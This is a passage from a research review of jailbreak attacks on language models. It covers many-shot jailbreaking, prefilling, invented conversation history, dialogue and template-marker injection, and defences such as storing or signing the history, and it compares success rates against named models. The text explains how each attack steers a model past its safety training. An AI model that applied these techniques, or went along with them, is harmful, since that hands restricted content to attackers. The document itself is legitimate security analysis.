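The left side measures how unlikely the model is to give a particular harmful reply, averaged over many requests, so a lower value is better for the attacker. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the value falls as examples are added, and K is the floor. With made-up values of 8 for C, 0.5 for α and zero for K, the right side is 8 after one example, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.03%. It falls to 2 (14%) with 16 examples and to 0.5 (61%) with 256.

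This can show whether a defence removes the weakness or only increases the number of examples an attacker needs. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised C but did not reduce α. They also trained models specifically to resist attacks with up to ten examples, then tested them with up to 30, and got much the same result. In the invented case, training that doubled C to 16 would force the attacker to use 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 61%. That may be enough protection for a model with a short context window, but it is less reassuring for one with a long window. Attackers can also reduce the number of examples they need by combining the attack with another jailbreak.

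The same kind of power law describes in-context learning on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions. If one mechanism causes both, developers may struggle to remove the weakness without damaging the model's useful ability to learn in context.

Changes to the prompt had mixed results. An operator can put examples of refusals before the conversation. Wei and colleagues found that two such examples reduced the success rate of a ten-example attack on Vicuna from 87% to 56%. Anil and colleagues found that refusal examples lowered the success rate of a 205-example attack only from 61% to 54%. Warnings placed before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%, but Anil and colleagues did not measure how much the warnings would impair ordinary use.

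An attacker also needs a source for the compliant answers. Wei and colleagues produced theirs by running GCG, the attack that requires a model's weights, on Vicuna. Anil and colleagues used a model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The attacker has to do this only once, because the same examples work against many models and requests.

The examples don't have to contain the information the attacker wants. Anil and colleagues got answers to requests about deception using examples from every category except deception. Examples from the discrimination category alone did not work, so variety seems to matter.

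Newer models resist the standard form of this attack much better. In tests by Miao and colleagues, many-shot jailbreaking never succeeded against GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. It succeeded on 3% of requests to GPT-4o and did best against a version of DeepSeek-R1, at 23.5%. They suspect that long lists of openly harmful examples trigger refusals. Miao and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and had little reason to optimize this one, but Crescendo's inventors also found many-shot jailbreaking weaker than conversation. A success rate of zero at one length doesn't rule out success at a greater length, as GPT-4's results with five and ten examples show.

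### The first words of the reply

Prefilling works on the reply itself instead of the text before it. A model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token y_t depends on the request x and on everything in the reply so far:

P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

An attacker who prefills the reply writes its first tokens, and the model continues from there. If someone asks for a fair review of a restaurant but begins the answer with "The soup was the worst I have ever eaten, because", the model is unlikely to praise the soup.

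Prefilling gets past refusals because safety training, at least in the models of 2023 and early 2024, mostly changed how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call such training shallow. In their tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of forbidden requests. The version of Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they prefilled its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Those five words provided most of the protection that safety training does, because text that starts with an apology seldom goes on to give instructions.

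When Qi and colleagues (2024) prefilled a safety-trained model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the figure was 57.0%. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) compares a larger model, Vicuna-13B, with a similar model that had no safety training, and finds that the training did not help against prefilling.

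A simplified case from Qi and colleagues shows how a model can look safe and still have this weakness. Divide a harmful reply h into its first token, h_1, and the rest, h_{>1}. With π for the model's probabilities, the probability of the whole reply is

π(h | x) = π(h_1 | x) × π(h_{>1} | x, h_1)

Training can reduce this product to zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second factor stays at one. The model then never produces the harmful reply by itself, but an attacker who supplies h_1 is certain to get the rest of it.

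Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once a prefill has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't normally begin a set of dangerous instructions and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises replies the model has written, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never has to continue from a harmful opening.

Qi and colleagues therefore trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. The success rate of the five-token prefill fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of the 40-token prefill from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model became only slightly less helpful on ordinary requests. The test used the same prefills before and after training, so it didn't measure how the retrained model would do against an adaptive attack. Even so, developers can make prefilling less successful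 by training the model, as well as by withdrawing the feature.

By 2026, most developers of open models had not solved the problem of prefill attacks. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 models. Their main test used 179 requests, chiefly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote five versions of each kind of prefill for every request, which gave the attacker 115 tries. They counted a request as successful if at least one try produced an answer that two judge models both rated as seriously helpful. The success rate approached 100% for nearly all of the recent models, and was 75% even for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the large ones.

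If each try were independent, a prefill that worked only 2% of the time would succeed at least once in 115 tries about 90% of the time. Struppek and colleagues dealt with this well by also sending each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests without one, so prefilling could add little. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused far more reliably without a prefill, but the best single kind of prefill succeeded on more than 90% of requests with only five tries, which repetition can't explain.

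The study also suggests that safety training now extends somewhat beyond the first few tokens of a response. A generic opening such as "Sure, I can help you with that" succeeded on only 19.6% of requests, averaged over six recent models. An opening that named the topic succeeded on 47.1%, and the most effective kind, which imitated internal system messages, succeeded on 73.7%. If training still affected only the first few tokens, the generic opening would probably have done better.

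Some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, are harder to jailbreak with a prefill. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, they succeeded on 25% of requests. Their success rate rose to at least 99% when they made the model skip its reasoning and prefilled the answer. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefill. That loss might matter to an attacker with a hard technical problem, but not to one who only wants facts. A prefill tailored to the model avoided most of the loss and still succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

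Several other reasoning models produced the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes, which makes sense when the attacker runs the model and can read everything it writes. The same output would be less useful to someone using a service that hides the reasoning.

Attackers who have a model's weights can edit them to remove refusals, a technique known as abliteration, instead of using prefilling. Struppek and colleagues tested three abliterated models, which complied with between 78.2% and 98.3% of requests, about as many as with prefilling. If a developer made an open model immune to prefilling, attackers would lose a convenient method but could still use abliteration.

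*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it relies on 2024 work by Qi and colleagues for this claim. The paper proposes training a model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. This spreads the effect of the training across the assessment, so less depends on the reply's first words. Overwriting the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, so an attacker who could write that part of the text would keep some influence.

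### An invented offer

In the Context Compliance Attack, which Russinovich and Salem published in March 2025, the attacker invents a short exchange in which the user raises a sensitive subject and the assistant says something brief about it, then asks whether the user would like more. The attacker then answers yes. The attack requires neither a long list of examples nor control over the first words of the model's reply.

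A book club's assistant might be instructed not to give away endings. Someone who wants to know how a detective novel ends could invent an earlier reply in which the assistant discusses the suspects and asks, "Shall I tell you who did it?" The only new message is "Yes, please", which contains nothing a filter would block, because the forbidden request appears as an offer in the assistant's invented reply.

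Russinovich and Salem tested the attack on 18 models with 11 tasks, which ranged from writing ransomware to writing a swearing-filled rant about inflation. They gave each task five trials, counted it as a success if the model produced the restricted content in any of them, and checked all the outputs by hand. Nearly all the models were vulnerable. The attack succeeded on every task with both sizes of Llama 3.1 they tested, but failed on several with OpenAI's o1. It failed on every task with the two Llama 2 models, the oldest in the test.

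Counting a task as a success if any of five trials works is a lenient measure. A model that complies 20% of the time has a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five trials. Russinovich and Salem say that most tasks succeeded on the first trial, so the success rates per trial were probably high in many cases, but they don't report them. They also give no results for the same requests without the invented exchange. Some of these models might have written a profane rant, or a story in which one man cuts another with a blade, if asked directly.

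The lenient measure makes Llama 2's resistance more impressive, because the two models resisted all 110 trials. Yet Llama-2-7B complied with 58% of AdvBench requests after ten examples of compliance, and 42.1% of the time after a five-token prefill. Russinovich and Salem don't explain the difference. A model's resistance to one kind of inserted text is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

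Miao and colleagues help explain what makes an invented reply effective with their Response Attack. An uncensored open model rewrites the forbidden request in milder terms, for example as research or fiction, and then writes a mildly harmful answer. The attacker presents both as an earlier exchange and asks the target model to go further. In experiments with only one try per request, the attack worked 78.8% of the time.

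They then removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. The reworded request succeeded 48.5% of the time without any invented reply, so a good deal of the attack's success comes from wording that anyone could type. Adding the invented reply raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points, but when the reply only agreed to help and gave no substance, the rate was 40.5%. The model seems to respond more to the material in the reply than to appearing to have agreed. This fits the earlier finding by Cheng and colleagues that another model's answers worked as well as the target's own.

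In the best version of the Response Attack, the invented reply already answers the forbidden question, and the attacker then asks for alternatives. Miao and colleagues argue that the target adds new harmful content, citing how little its wording overlaps with the invented reply, but a paraphrase would also overlap little. Their other version is more convincing because it supplies only an outline and asks the target to fill in the details, as an attacker who lacked the knowledge would have to do. With up to three tries, it succeeded on 89.1% of requests, still above ActorAttack's 82.8%.

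### Which attacks fit in a message box

Miao and colleagues also tested whether their attack needs separate assistant turns. They put the whole invented exchange into a single user message, once with speakers' labels and once as plain paragraphs. The average success rates were 74.6% and 74.8%, compared with 78.7% for the version with separate turns. Success rates fell by roughly 10 to 13 percentage points on GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3 model, but hardly changed on most of the others.

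Someone who could only send a user message could still get most of the benefit of inventing a reply. This is a problem for the view that control over the context is the most important capability, at least if control means special access. However, in the experiments these messages went directly to the models, and a public chat service may add filters or limit message length.

| Attack | From an ordinary message box | Through a programming interface | With the weights |
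|---|---|---|---|
| In-context attack | Possible as pasted text, if the message can be long enough | Yes | Yes, within the model's context window |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | The standard form does not work; pasted variants are possible but very long | Yes, where the customer can supply past replies | Yes, within the model's context window |
| Prefilling | No | Only where the provider accepts an unfinished reply | Yes |
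| Context Compliance Attack | No, except as a pasted imitation | Yes, where the customer supplies the history | Yes |
| Response Attack | As a single message, with a modest loss of success | Yes, where the customer supplies the history | Yes |

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes example-based attacks as black-box and lists prompt length as a constraint. The constraint is mild for the in-context attack, which uses at most 20 examples, but more serious for attacks that use hundreds.

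Anil and colleagues say that the standard many-shot attack requires a programming interface, because ChatGPT and Claude's website don't let users insert invented turns. But they also tried replacing the usual speaker labels with "Question" and "Answer", translating the labels, and swapping the two speakers. Adding examples still strengthened the attack at least as quickly after each change, and the changes seemed to make it more effective overall. Users can type "Question" and "Answer" in an ordinary message, so an attacker might not need the programming interface if the message box allows enough text.

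The Context Compliance Attack depends more directly on access. Microsoft's post about the research, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, says that Copilot and ChatGPT are not susceptible because they keep the conversation on their own servers, and it recommends that other providers store the history or sign it. Either measure prevents an attacker from inserting a false assistant turn, but not from imitating one inside a user's message, which the results of the Response Attack suggest can work.

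Only prefilling, which places the first words of the model's answer before the model generates the rest, is entirely impossible from a message box. A user can ask the model to begin its answer with certain words, and Anil and colleagues found that adding such a request made many-shot jailbreaking more effective, but the model may still begin differently.

Whether a customer can prefill a model's replies depends on both the model and how the customer accesses it. Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro tried to prefill the replies of 11 models through four providers. OpenAI doesn't allow prefilling on its own interface, and Do quotes one of its engineers saying that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". But Do could prefill GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. Amazon's Bedrock service rejected the attempts, and Google's Vertex AI accepted them for only some models.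 Common programs for running open models accept prefilling by default.

Every model that accepted a prefill failed at least occasionally, but the rates were low. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 15.7% of 420 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 in 8.3%, GPT-4o in 1.4% and GPT-4o-mini in 0.5%. These figures count each attempt separately, while Struppek and colleagues gave the attacker 115 tries at each request, so the reported rates exaggerate the difference between the two studies' results. Do's test, which was run with a scanner that Trend Micro sells, also included attempts to extract the system prompt, and it counted some very mild outputs as successes, such as a one-line script that makes a browser display a pop-up message.

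Most of Do's successful attacks combined a prefill with invented earlier turns in which the model had agreed to an unrestricted role. The simple openings that had worked on older models were often not enough alone. Do also cites a 2026 paper by Africa and colleagues, which found that some newer models, particularly Claude Opus 4.5, can detect when someone else has written the start of their reply. Such a model could treat the inserted text as a sign of an attack and become more likely to refuse.

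## Whether control of the conversation history is a privilege

To write a model's past replies, an attacker needs an API account or a computer that can run an open model. Neither is much of an obstacle. Anthropic reports that campaigns to copy the abilities of advanced models often use thousands of fake accounts. But control of the conversation history is a privilege for the many people who use language models only through finished products, where they can write only their own messages.

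### Why services trust the history they receive

A programming interface that keeps no record of the conversation has to accept the customer's account of what the model said earlier. Russinovich and Salem explain that developers adopted this design for scalability and efficiency. Each request contains everything needed to answer it, so any server can handle it. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Create a conversation* says that messages with the assistant's label are "presumed to have been generated by the model". The model cannot check this, because an invented reply arrives inside the same markers as a real one.

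Honest businesses also have reasons to change the conversation history. They may replace the early turns of a long conversation with a summary, delete a password a customer pasted in by mistake, or continue a conversation that began with another company's model. Anthropic accepts a turn from another provider's model as plain text. A service that rejected every reply it couldn't trace to its own model would interfere with all these uses.

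The "client" that supplies the history is usually a business's computer, not a member of the public. Suppose a shop builds an assistant on a stateless interface. If the shop's server stores each conversation, a customer can't alter the assistant's replies, but if the shop's web page keeps the conversation in the customer's browser and sends it all back each time, anyone with modest technical skill can rewrite it. The shop can fix this without waiting for the model's developer.

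People can run an open-weight model without going through a service, and whoever runs the model assembles the entire context. Russinovich and Salem consider open models particularly susceptible to invented history for this reason.

### The Dialogue Injection Attack

*Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng et al., March 2025) argues that an attacker can control the conversation history even through a chat window. It compares the method to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Here the attacker types an imitation of the chat template's markers. If the service passes them through, the model reads one message as several turns, including some that appear to be its own.

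They call this black-box but classify prefilling as grey-box, reasoning that chat services don't let users write the model's reply. An attacker who invents several complete replies controls far more of the assistant's text than one who supplies five words of the next reply, so the labels are a poor guide to privilege.

Finding out which markers to imitate is not very hard. Many products run on published models, and Meng and colleagues found that a developer can't easily give such a model a new template. When they retrained Gemma-2-2B on 10,000 examples in another model's format, its score on a general test of answer quality fell from 41.2 to 28.8. They also designed a probe to identify which of two known templates a model uses, and with ten queries it was right about 90% of the time. An operator who relies on keeping the template secret is therefore taking a considerable risk.

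The probe can work only if the software treats typed markers as real ones. A service can prevent this by deleting the markers from user messages or converting them to ordinary characters, so the invented dialogue stays inside the user's turn as a quotation. This resembles the standard protection against SQL injection, which keeps what a user types separate from the commands. Removing or converting markers doesn't stop an attacker with a programming interface, who can label a message as the assistant's without typing them.

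Even in a chat window, stripping the markers may not defeat the attack. Miao and colleagues found that their invented exchange worked nearly as well when they pasted it into a single user message. Meng and colleagues did not test theirs in that form. In their main experiments, they ran eight open models locally and reached GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's programming interface rather than a web page. Their results are good evidence of what customers of such interfaces can do, but they don't show that the attack works from a commercial chat window.

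In the first of the attack's two versions, the invented history contains a partial reply that starts to comply, followed by a complaint that the assistant stopped too soon. For example, someone using a crossword tutor that gives only hints might invent a reply that begins "The answer to seven across is", then ask the tutor to finish it. This imitates prefilling, but the attacker doesn't write any of the new reply.

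The second version gives the model a small language exercise to complete before answering. Meng and colleagues had noticed that the opening of a harmful answer became more probable when a paragraph of harmless text came before it, even if the two were barely related. That fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affected the first few tokens of a reply, since the exercise fills those tokens with harmless text.

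With ten queries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of AdvBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 82% of those to GPT-4o, both 2024 models. The attacker reworded the request after each failure, so these figures reflect repeated attempts as well as invented history. With a single query, the second version succeeded on 65.4% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 52.8% of those to GPT-4o, as judged by LlamaGuard-2, which generally found fewer successes than the study's other automated judge.

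On Gemma-2-9B, the first version succeeded on 90.6% of requests with one query, and the second on 28.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the first version never succeeded with one query, although it had succeeded on 57.1% of requests on the slightly older Llama-3-8B. Meng and colleagues suspect that developers had begun to train models against prefilling, and that this also protected the newer model against imitations of prefilling.

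Both versions also insert a new system prompt. When Meng and colleagues left it out, the first version's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 57.1% to 1.0%, while the second version's fell only from 60.2% to 50.2%. The first version evidently requires control of both the operator's instructions and the assistant's replies. A developer's direct customer controls both, but a shop's customer normally controls neither.

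Meng and colleagues then tested five defences on Gemma-2-9B and measured the pass rate, which is the share of successful attack prompts that still got past the defence.

| Defence | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter, applied to prompts | 100% | 72.5% |
| Filter for statistically unusual text | 100% | 100% |
| Protective system prompt | 100% | 79.8% |
| Safety reminder added to each input | 98.5% | 87.1% |
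| Second model that checks the input | 65.1% | 69.0% |
| Average | 93% | 82% |

These averages make the defences look worse than they may be. The filter for unusual text was designed to catch strings of gibberish, and every rival attack in the comparison passed it too. Excluding that filter, the averages are 91% and 77%. The pass rates also leave out attacks that had already failed. The second version succeeded on only 28.7% of requests to this model in one try, so a pass rate of 82% would mean a success rate of about 23%.

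The moderation filter's failure is more informative. Meng and colleagues explain that the last message hides the attack's purpose because it only asks the assistant to improve its previous answer. That explanation makes sense if the filter gives most weight to the last message. A filter that gave equal weight to the invented turns would have much more evidence of the attack's purpose.

They left out defences that read the model's output, arguing that such a detector has to wait for the complete reply, while chat services send each reply to the user as the model writes it. This is a serious omission, because their judges, LlamaGuard-2 and LlamaGuard-3, are themselves safety classifiers that read replies. A service that ran one of them on its outputs would presumably have caught many of the replies that the study counted as successes. A provider also doesn't always have to wait for a complete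 reply, since Anthropic's release notes mention refusals that arrive partway through one.

### Edited, borrowed and saved text

Some features of ordinary products give users part of the control they would get from inventing a history. The simplest is message editing, which the Crescendo attack uses to backtrack. It requires only an edit button, and the history stays genuine, although the user has chosen which replies to keep.

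Switching models in the middle of a conversation is harder to classify. On services that allow it, a user can ask the early questions of a model that refuses less, then select a stronger one for the last request. The user has not made up any replies, but the second model receives replies it did not write, under the same assistant label as its own replies. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with Mixtral's answers suggests that this could help an attacker, though they pasted the answers into a user message instead of switching models.

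Anthropic mostly restricts the transfer of sessions and reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards, to stop people from copying the advanced models' abilities. Someone attempting a jailbreak would usually want to go in the opposite direction, from the weaker model to the stronger one. On Anthropic's own interface, a conversation that moves onto Claude Fable 5.2 keeps the reasoning from other Claude models, according to the release notes. A switch can also happen without the user choosing it, because Anthropic lets developers send a request to a second model after the first refuses. When the conversation returns to the first model, that model reads the second one's reasoning as well as its own.

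Saved memories and personal instructions are text that a service adds to later conversations. They are part of the context but not of the current conversation's history, because they aren't presented as replies the model has just given. A user may fill them with lies, as the fraudster in the Talos logs did with a claim of prior approval, but the user could type the same lies in a message. Saving the text makes it appear in every later conversation, and may give it more authority if the service places it near the system prompt. An employer may be able to see the saved text. Since October 2026, Anthropic has let business customers retrieve the instructions their staff save in Claude's apps.

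Coding agents also read instruction files that a user keeps alongside a project. Writing one is a normal part of using the tool, and the user is openly its author, so it isn't fabricated history. A file that came with someone else's code is more worrying, because the user may never have read it. If a user wouldn't expect Claude to trust a file, Anthropic advises developers to send it only as a tool result, which separates it from the user's own instructions.

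In all four cases, an ordinary user can shape the context without a programming interface or knowledge of the template, but cannot freely write the model's last reply. These cases are better understood as partial control than as either genuine conversation or fabricated history.

### Storing and signing the history

Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies for invented replies. The first is for the provider to store each conversation and accept only the new message from the customer, so that customers can't rewrite earlier turns. They warn that storing every user's conversations could be expensive. The provider would also be holding data that some customers would prefer it to delete at once.

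The second remedy is a cryptographic signature, a code that the server computes from the conversation and a secret key:

s_t = F(k, H_t)

Here H_t is the conversation up to and including the model's reply at turn t, k is the key, and F is a function chosen so that nobody can feasibly produce a valid code without the key. The server sends the code s_t with its reply. When the customer sends the history back, the server recomputes the code. If the customer has changed even one word, the codes won't match and the server can reject the request. The server has to store only the key, which is why Russinovich and Salem consider this approach more scalable.

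The code must cover the whole history. If the server signed each reply separately, an attacker could combine genuine replies from several conversations into one that never happened.

Signing would not stop an attacker from backtracking. If the model refuses the fourth message, the first three turns and their code, H_3 and s_3, remain valid, so the attacker can resend them with a different fourth message. Storage also allows this if the provider lets customers return to an earlier point. OpenAI, for example, lets a programmer continue from a stored response by giving its identifier, and two continuations can branch from the same response. To prevent this, a provider would have to forbid branching, which would also stop users from editing earlier messages.

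Neither remedy protects open models much. Russinovich and Salem suggest building the check into the model, so that it rejects any history without a valid signature. But someone who runs the model on their own computer also has the software that signs its genuine replies. They could sign invented replies with it, or remove the check.

### What developers now restrict

The large developers have adopted parts of these remedies, mostly for other reasons.

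| Developer | Storing the history | Signing or checking the history | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Optional, in beta | Checks the history before each record of reasoning; visible replies need no signature | Models after Claude 4.5 reject it |
| OpenAI | Optional | Encrypts reasoning; presumes that assistant messages are real | Not available on its own interface |
| Google | On by default in the newer interface, but customers can turn it off | Requires signatures on some tool requests, not on text | Recent models reject it, according to EvoLink |

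All three companies still let customers send their own conversation history instead of using a stored one, and an attacker can do the same as long as storage is optional. Google recommends its newer interface, which stores conversations, but fully supports the older one. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but customers can turn this off. Anthropic introduced stored conversations in November 2026, mainly to make requests smaller and replies faster. It deletes them within an hour of their last use, so a customer who returns the next day has to send the history again.

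A stored conversation can also begin with invented replies, because OpenAI lets programmers add existing messages, up to 20 at a time, when they create one. This helps businesses move their records from another system, but it means that storage protects the later turns from tampering without showing that the first ones are real.

Anthropic's check on encrypted reasoning comes closest to the signature that Russinovich and Salem proposed. But it applies only when a customer sends a record of that reasoning back, so it doesn't cover an attacker who makes up a conversation from the beginning and has no record to send.

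The check also gives some idea of the problems that signing everything would cause. Anthropic warns that programs which shorten old turns, insert reminders or change tools partway through a conversation may need adjustment, and it has built new features to replace these edits. Programs can discard the affected reasoning instead, but this can significantly increase the number of tokens the model produces. If Anthropic also signed the visible replies, businesses would have the same problems whenever they wanted to correct or import a conversation.

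Google's *Thought signatures* describes a narrower check. When a Gemini 3 model asks to use a tool, its request carries a signature, and Google returns an error if the customer omits it during the same turn. Google does not check earlier turns or require signatures on ordinary text. It also documents a placeholder that skips the check for customers who import a history from another model. The signatures are there to preserve the model's reasoning between steps, so the check should be neither counted as a defence against jailbreaks nor criticised for failing as one.

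Developers have restricted prefilling much more firmly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 belongs to the last generation of Anthropic's models that accepts a prefill. Anthropic has retired it from its own platforms, but its partners set their own retirement dates. EvoLink (2026), a vendor that publishes guidance for developers, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reject any request that ends with the model's turn. Google released both in July and has said that the rule will apply to its later models.

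The ban on prefilling covers only an assistant message placed last in the conversation, which is how Anthropic defines a prefill. It doesn't prevent the first version of the Dialogue Injection Attack, which puts the same kind of text one turn earlier and asks the model to continue. This attack is less reliable than prefilling, with a success rate of only 13.3% on GPT-4o in a single try.

Requiring the server to store or sign the whole conversation would stop attackers from inventing assistant turns, but not from pasting a dialogue into a user message, because the user really did send that message. It would not affect Crescendo either. Storage and signing establish who wrote each message, and the target model does write every reply in a Crescendo conversation, so those replies would be stored or signed as genuine.

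### Whether these attacks count against the model

Xu and colleagues excluded prefilling from their survey's evaluation because they wanted to measure the model's own behaviour rather than "external manipulations". There is a good argument for this, since a researcher comparing two methods of safety training needs a measure that doesn't depend on the provider's choice of interface. The same model will appear weaker behind an interface that accepts prefills than behind one that rejects them, and the provider can change the interface without retraining the model. One could exclude invented history for the same reason.

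However, Xu and colleagues apply the exclusion inconsistently. Their evaluation includes white-box attackers, who can use the model's parameters to optimise a prompt. Anyone with that much access can also write the first words of the model's reply, so it is odd to exclude this simpler method.

How a model continues inserted text is also part of its behaviour. Qi and colleagues made prefilling far less successful by training a model to recover from a bad start. An evaluation that left out prefilling would not measure this improvement, even though people who run that model can prefill it.

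Deployed systems expose these capabilities, though not all to the same people. For a closed model in a chat product that stores its own history, a test can leave out prefilling and separate invented turns and still fairly represent what users can do, as long as it includes dialogue pasted into a message. For the same model behind a programming interface, the test should include invented replies, since the documentation explains how to send them. For an open model, it should also include prefilling. A single attack success rate can't describe all three cases, so researchers would do better to report one for each level of access, using the same requests and the same number of tries.

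## How much comes from the conversation and how much from repeated tries

The number of tries can change a success rate as much as the level of access does. *M2S* (2025), which presents a way to compress multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages, cites figures from 2024 research that seem to show how much conversation helps attackers. People who attacked over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of the tasks in HarmBench, while automated single-turn attacks on strongly defended models succeeded on fewer than 10%.

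But the attacks in this comparison differ in whether a person or a program carried them out, as well as in the number of turns. A person can rephrase a refused request many times, and *M2S* treats that labour as the method's main drawback. Each extra message adds text to the context, and the reply may show the attacker what leads the model to refuse. It also gives the attacker another chance to succeed by luck, as would sending the same request again in a new conversation.

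### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each run of an attack succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of N runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If an attack has a 20% chance of succeeding on each run, all ten runs fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 89% of the time. Researchers could therefore correctly report the same attack as 20% effective per run or about 89% effective over ten runs.

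The formula can also convert the effect of a conversation into an equivalent number of direct requests. In the tests by Kumarappan and Mujoo, a script of five messages raised the success rate on GPT-4o mini from 0.7% to 33.5%. An attacker who sent only the last message would need about 58 independent tries to match that rate. On GPT-5, the script raised the rate from 28.9% to 43.9%, which is less than the attacker would gain from one extra try, since two independent tries with only the last message would have about a 49% chance of at least one success.

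These conversions assume that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that an attack works 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. The average is still 20%, but ten runs succeed at least once on only about 50% of tasks, instead of the 89% the formula gives. For a given average, the formula gives the highest rate that independent runs could be expected to reach, and the real rate falls further below that as tasks vary more in difficulty. The 58 tries are therefore a minimum, and two tries on GPT-5 might not quite be enough.

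Real attacks vary widely in how much they gain from repetition. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 10,389 scripted multi-turn attacks and also tests several older collections, running each script up to ten times. On GPT-4.1-mini, scripts from the RedQueen collection succeeded 58.2% of the time on the first try and 93.0% within ten. Scripts from CoSafe succeeded 55.2% of the time on the first try but only 66.3% within ten. Most CoSafe scripts apparently either worked within a few tries or failed all ten, so an attacker whose script had failed a few times would have done better to change it.

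### Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking in 2024

When Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo with other automated attacks, they published both the average success rate per run and the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeded. They used 50 tasks from AdvBench and ran most of the attacks ten times on each. The table includes the Contextual Interaction Attack, Cheng and colleagues' method of asking harmless preliminary questions. The fourth column shows the result of applying the formula to the average for GPT-4, as if all 50 tasks were equally hard.

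| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, at least one of ten | GPT-4, if tasks were equally hard | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | over 99.9% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 99.4% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 99.0% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 98.8% | 42.4% | 92% |

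If many-shot jailbreaking had succeeded 37% of the time on every task, it would have succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 99% of tasks. It did so on 86%, so some tasks must have been much harder for it than others. On GPT-4, PAIR did better than many-shot jailbreaking in the average run but worse over ten runs, so which attack ranks higher depends on which measure a paper reports.

Crescendo leads on both measures, but its lead is much smaller after repeated tries. On Gemini Pro, it beat many-shot jailbreaking by 47 percentage points in the average run and by 12 over ten runs. Once several attacks approach 100%, the gap between them depends on a few very hard tasks. A fifth attack, Chain of Attack, scored 22% on GPT-4, but this isn't comparable with Crescendo's 98% because Russinovich and colleagues used Chain of Attack's default settings, which already include parallel runs, and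 did not repeat it ten times.

Comparing average runs also treats unequal amounts of effort as equal. A many-shot run is one message, while a Crescendo run can contain twenty and counts as a success if the judge approves any of the replies. On GPT-4, ten many-shot messages succeeded on 86% of tasks, while one Crescendo run of up to twenty messages succeeded on 56.2%. Many-shot jailbreaking therefore looks more efficient per message, but probably not per token, since 128 of its examples came to about 33,000 tokens.

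Russinovich and colleagues also had to rebuild the many-shot attack, because its inventors had not released their code. The original examples came from a private model, and the public model the inventors suggested instead did not produce usable ones. The team took examples from another dataset and used 100 of them rather than the recommended 128, to stay within GPT-4's limits.

Using 100 examples instead of 128 probably made little difference. With the invented values used earlier to illustrate the power law, that reduction lowers the chance of success from 49% to 45%. Changing the examples may have mattered more, since Anil and colleagues found that variety affects how well the attack works. The 37% is the score of a reconstruction by the inventors of a rival method, and the original might have done better.

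The table doesn't include results for sending the plain request ten or twenty times, so it can't show how much of any attack's success came from repeated tries. The profanity experiment is better evidence that conversation matters, because it measured the model's probabilities directly, and retries could not inflate them.

### Five attacks on the same budget

*MT-JailBench* (May 2026) tests how much the success of multi-turn attacks depends on their budgets. Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on the same 159 HarmBench tasks. Two were Crescendo and the foot-in-the-door attack, and the other three make heavy use of retries. Chain of Attack can backtrack repeatedly until a conversation succeeds. ActorBreaker approaches the forbidden subject through a related "actor" and can switch to another. X-Teaming uses several AI agents to plan the conversation and can restart it with a new plan.

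Zhang and colleagues first ran each attack as its inventors had designed it, with up to 50 messages to the target. They then ran it with at most ten messages, three retries at any turn and no restarts. Three judges checked the replies. The two from Chain of Attack and the foot-in-the-door attack gave yes-or-no answers, and the third used a five-point scale. The table shows the success rates on GPT-5, a model from 2025.

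| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Tight budget, own judge | Original budget, all three judges agree | Tight budget, all three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
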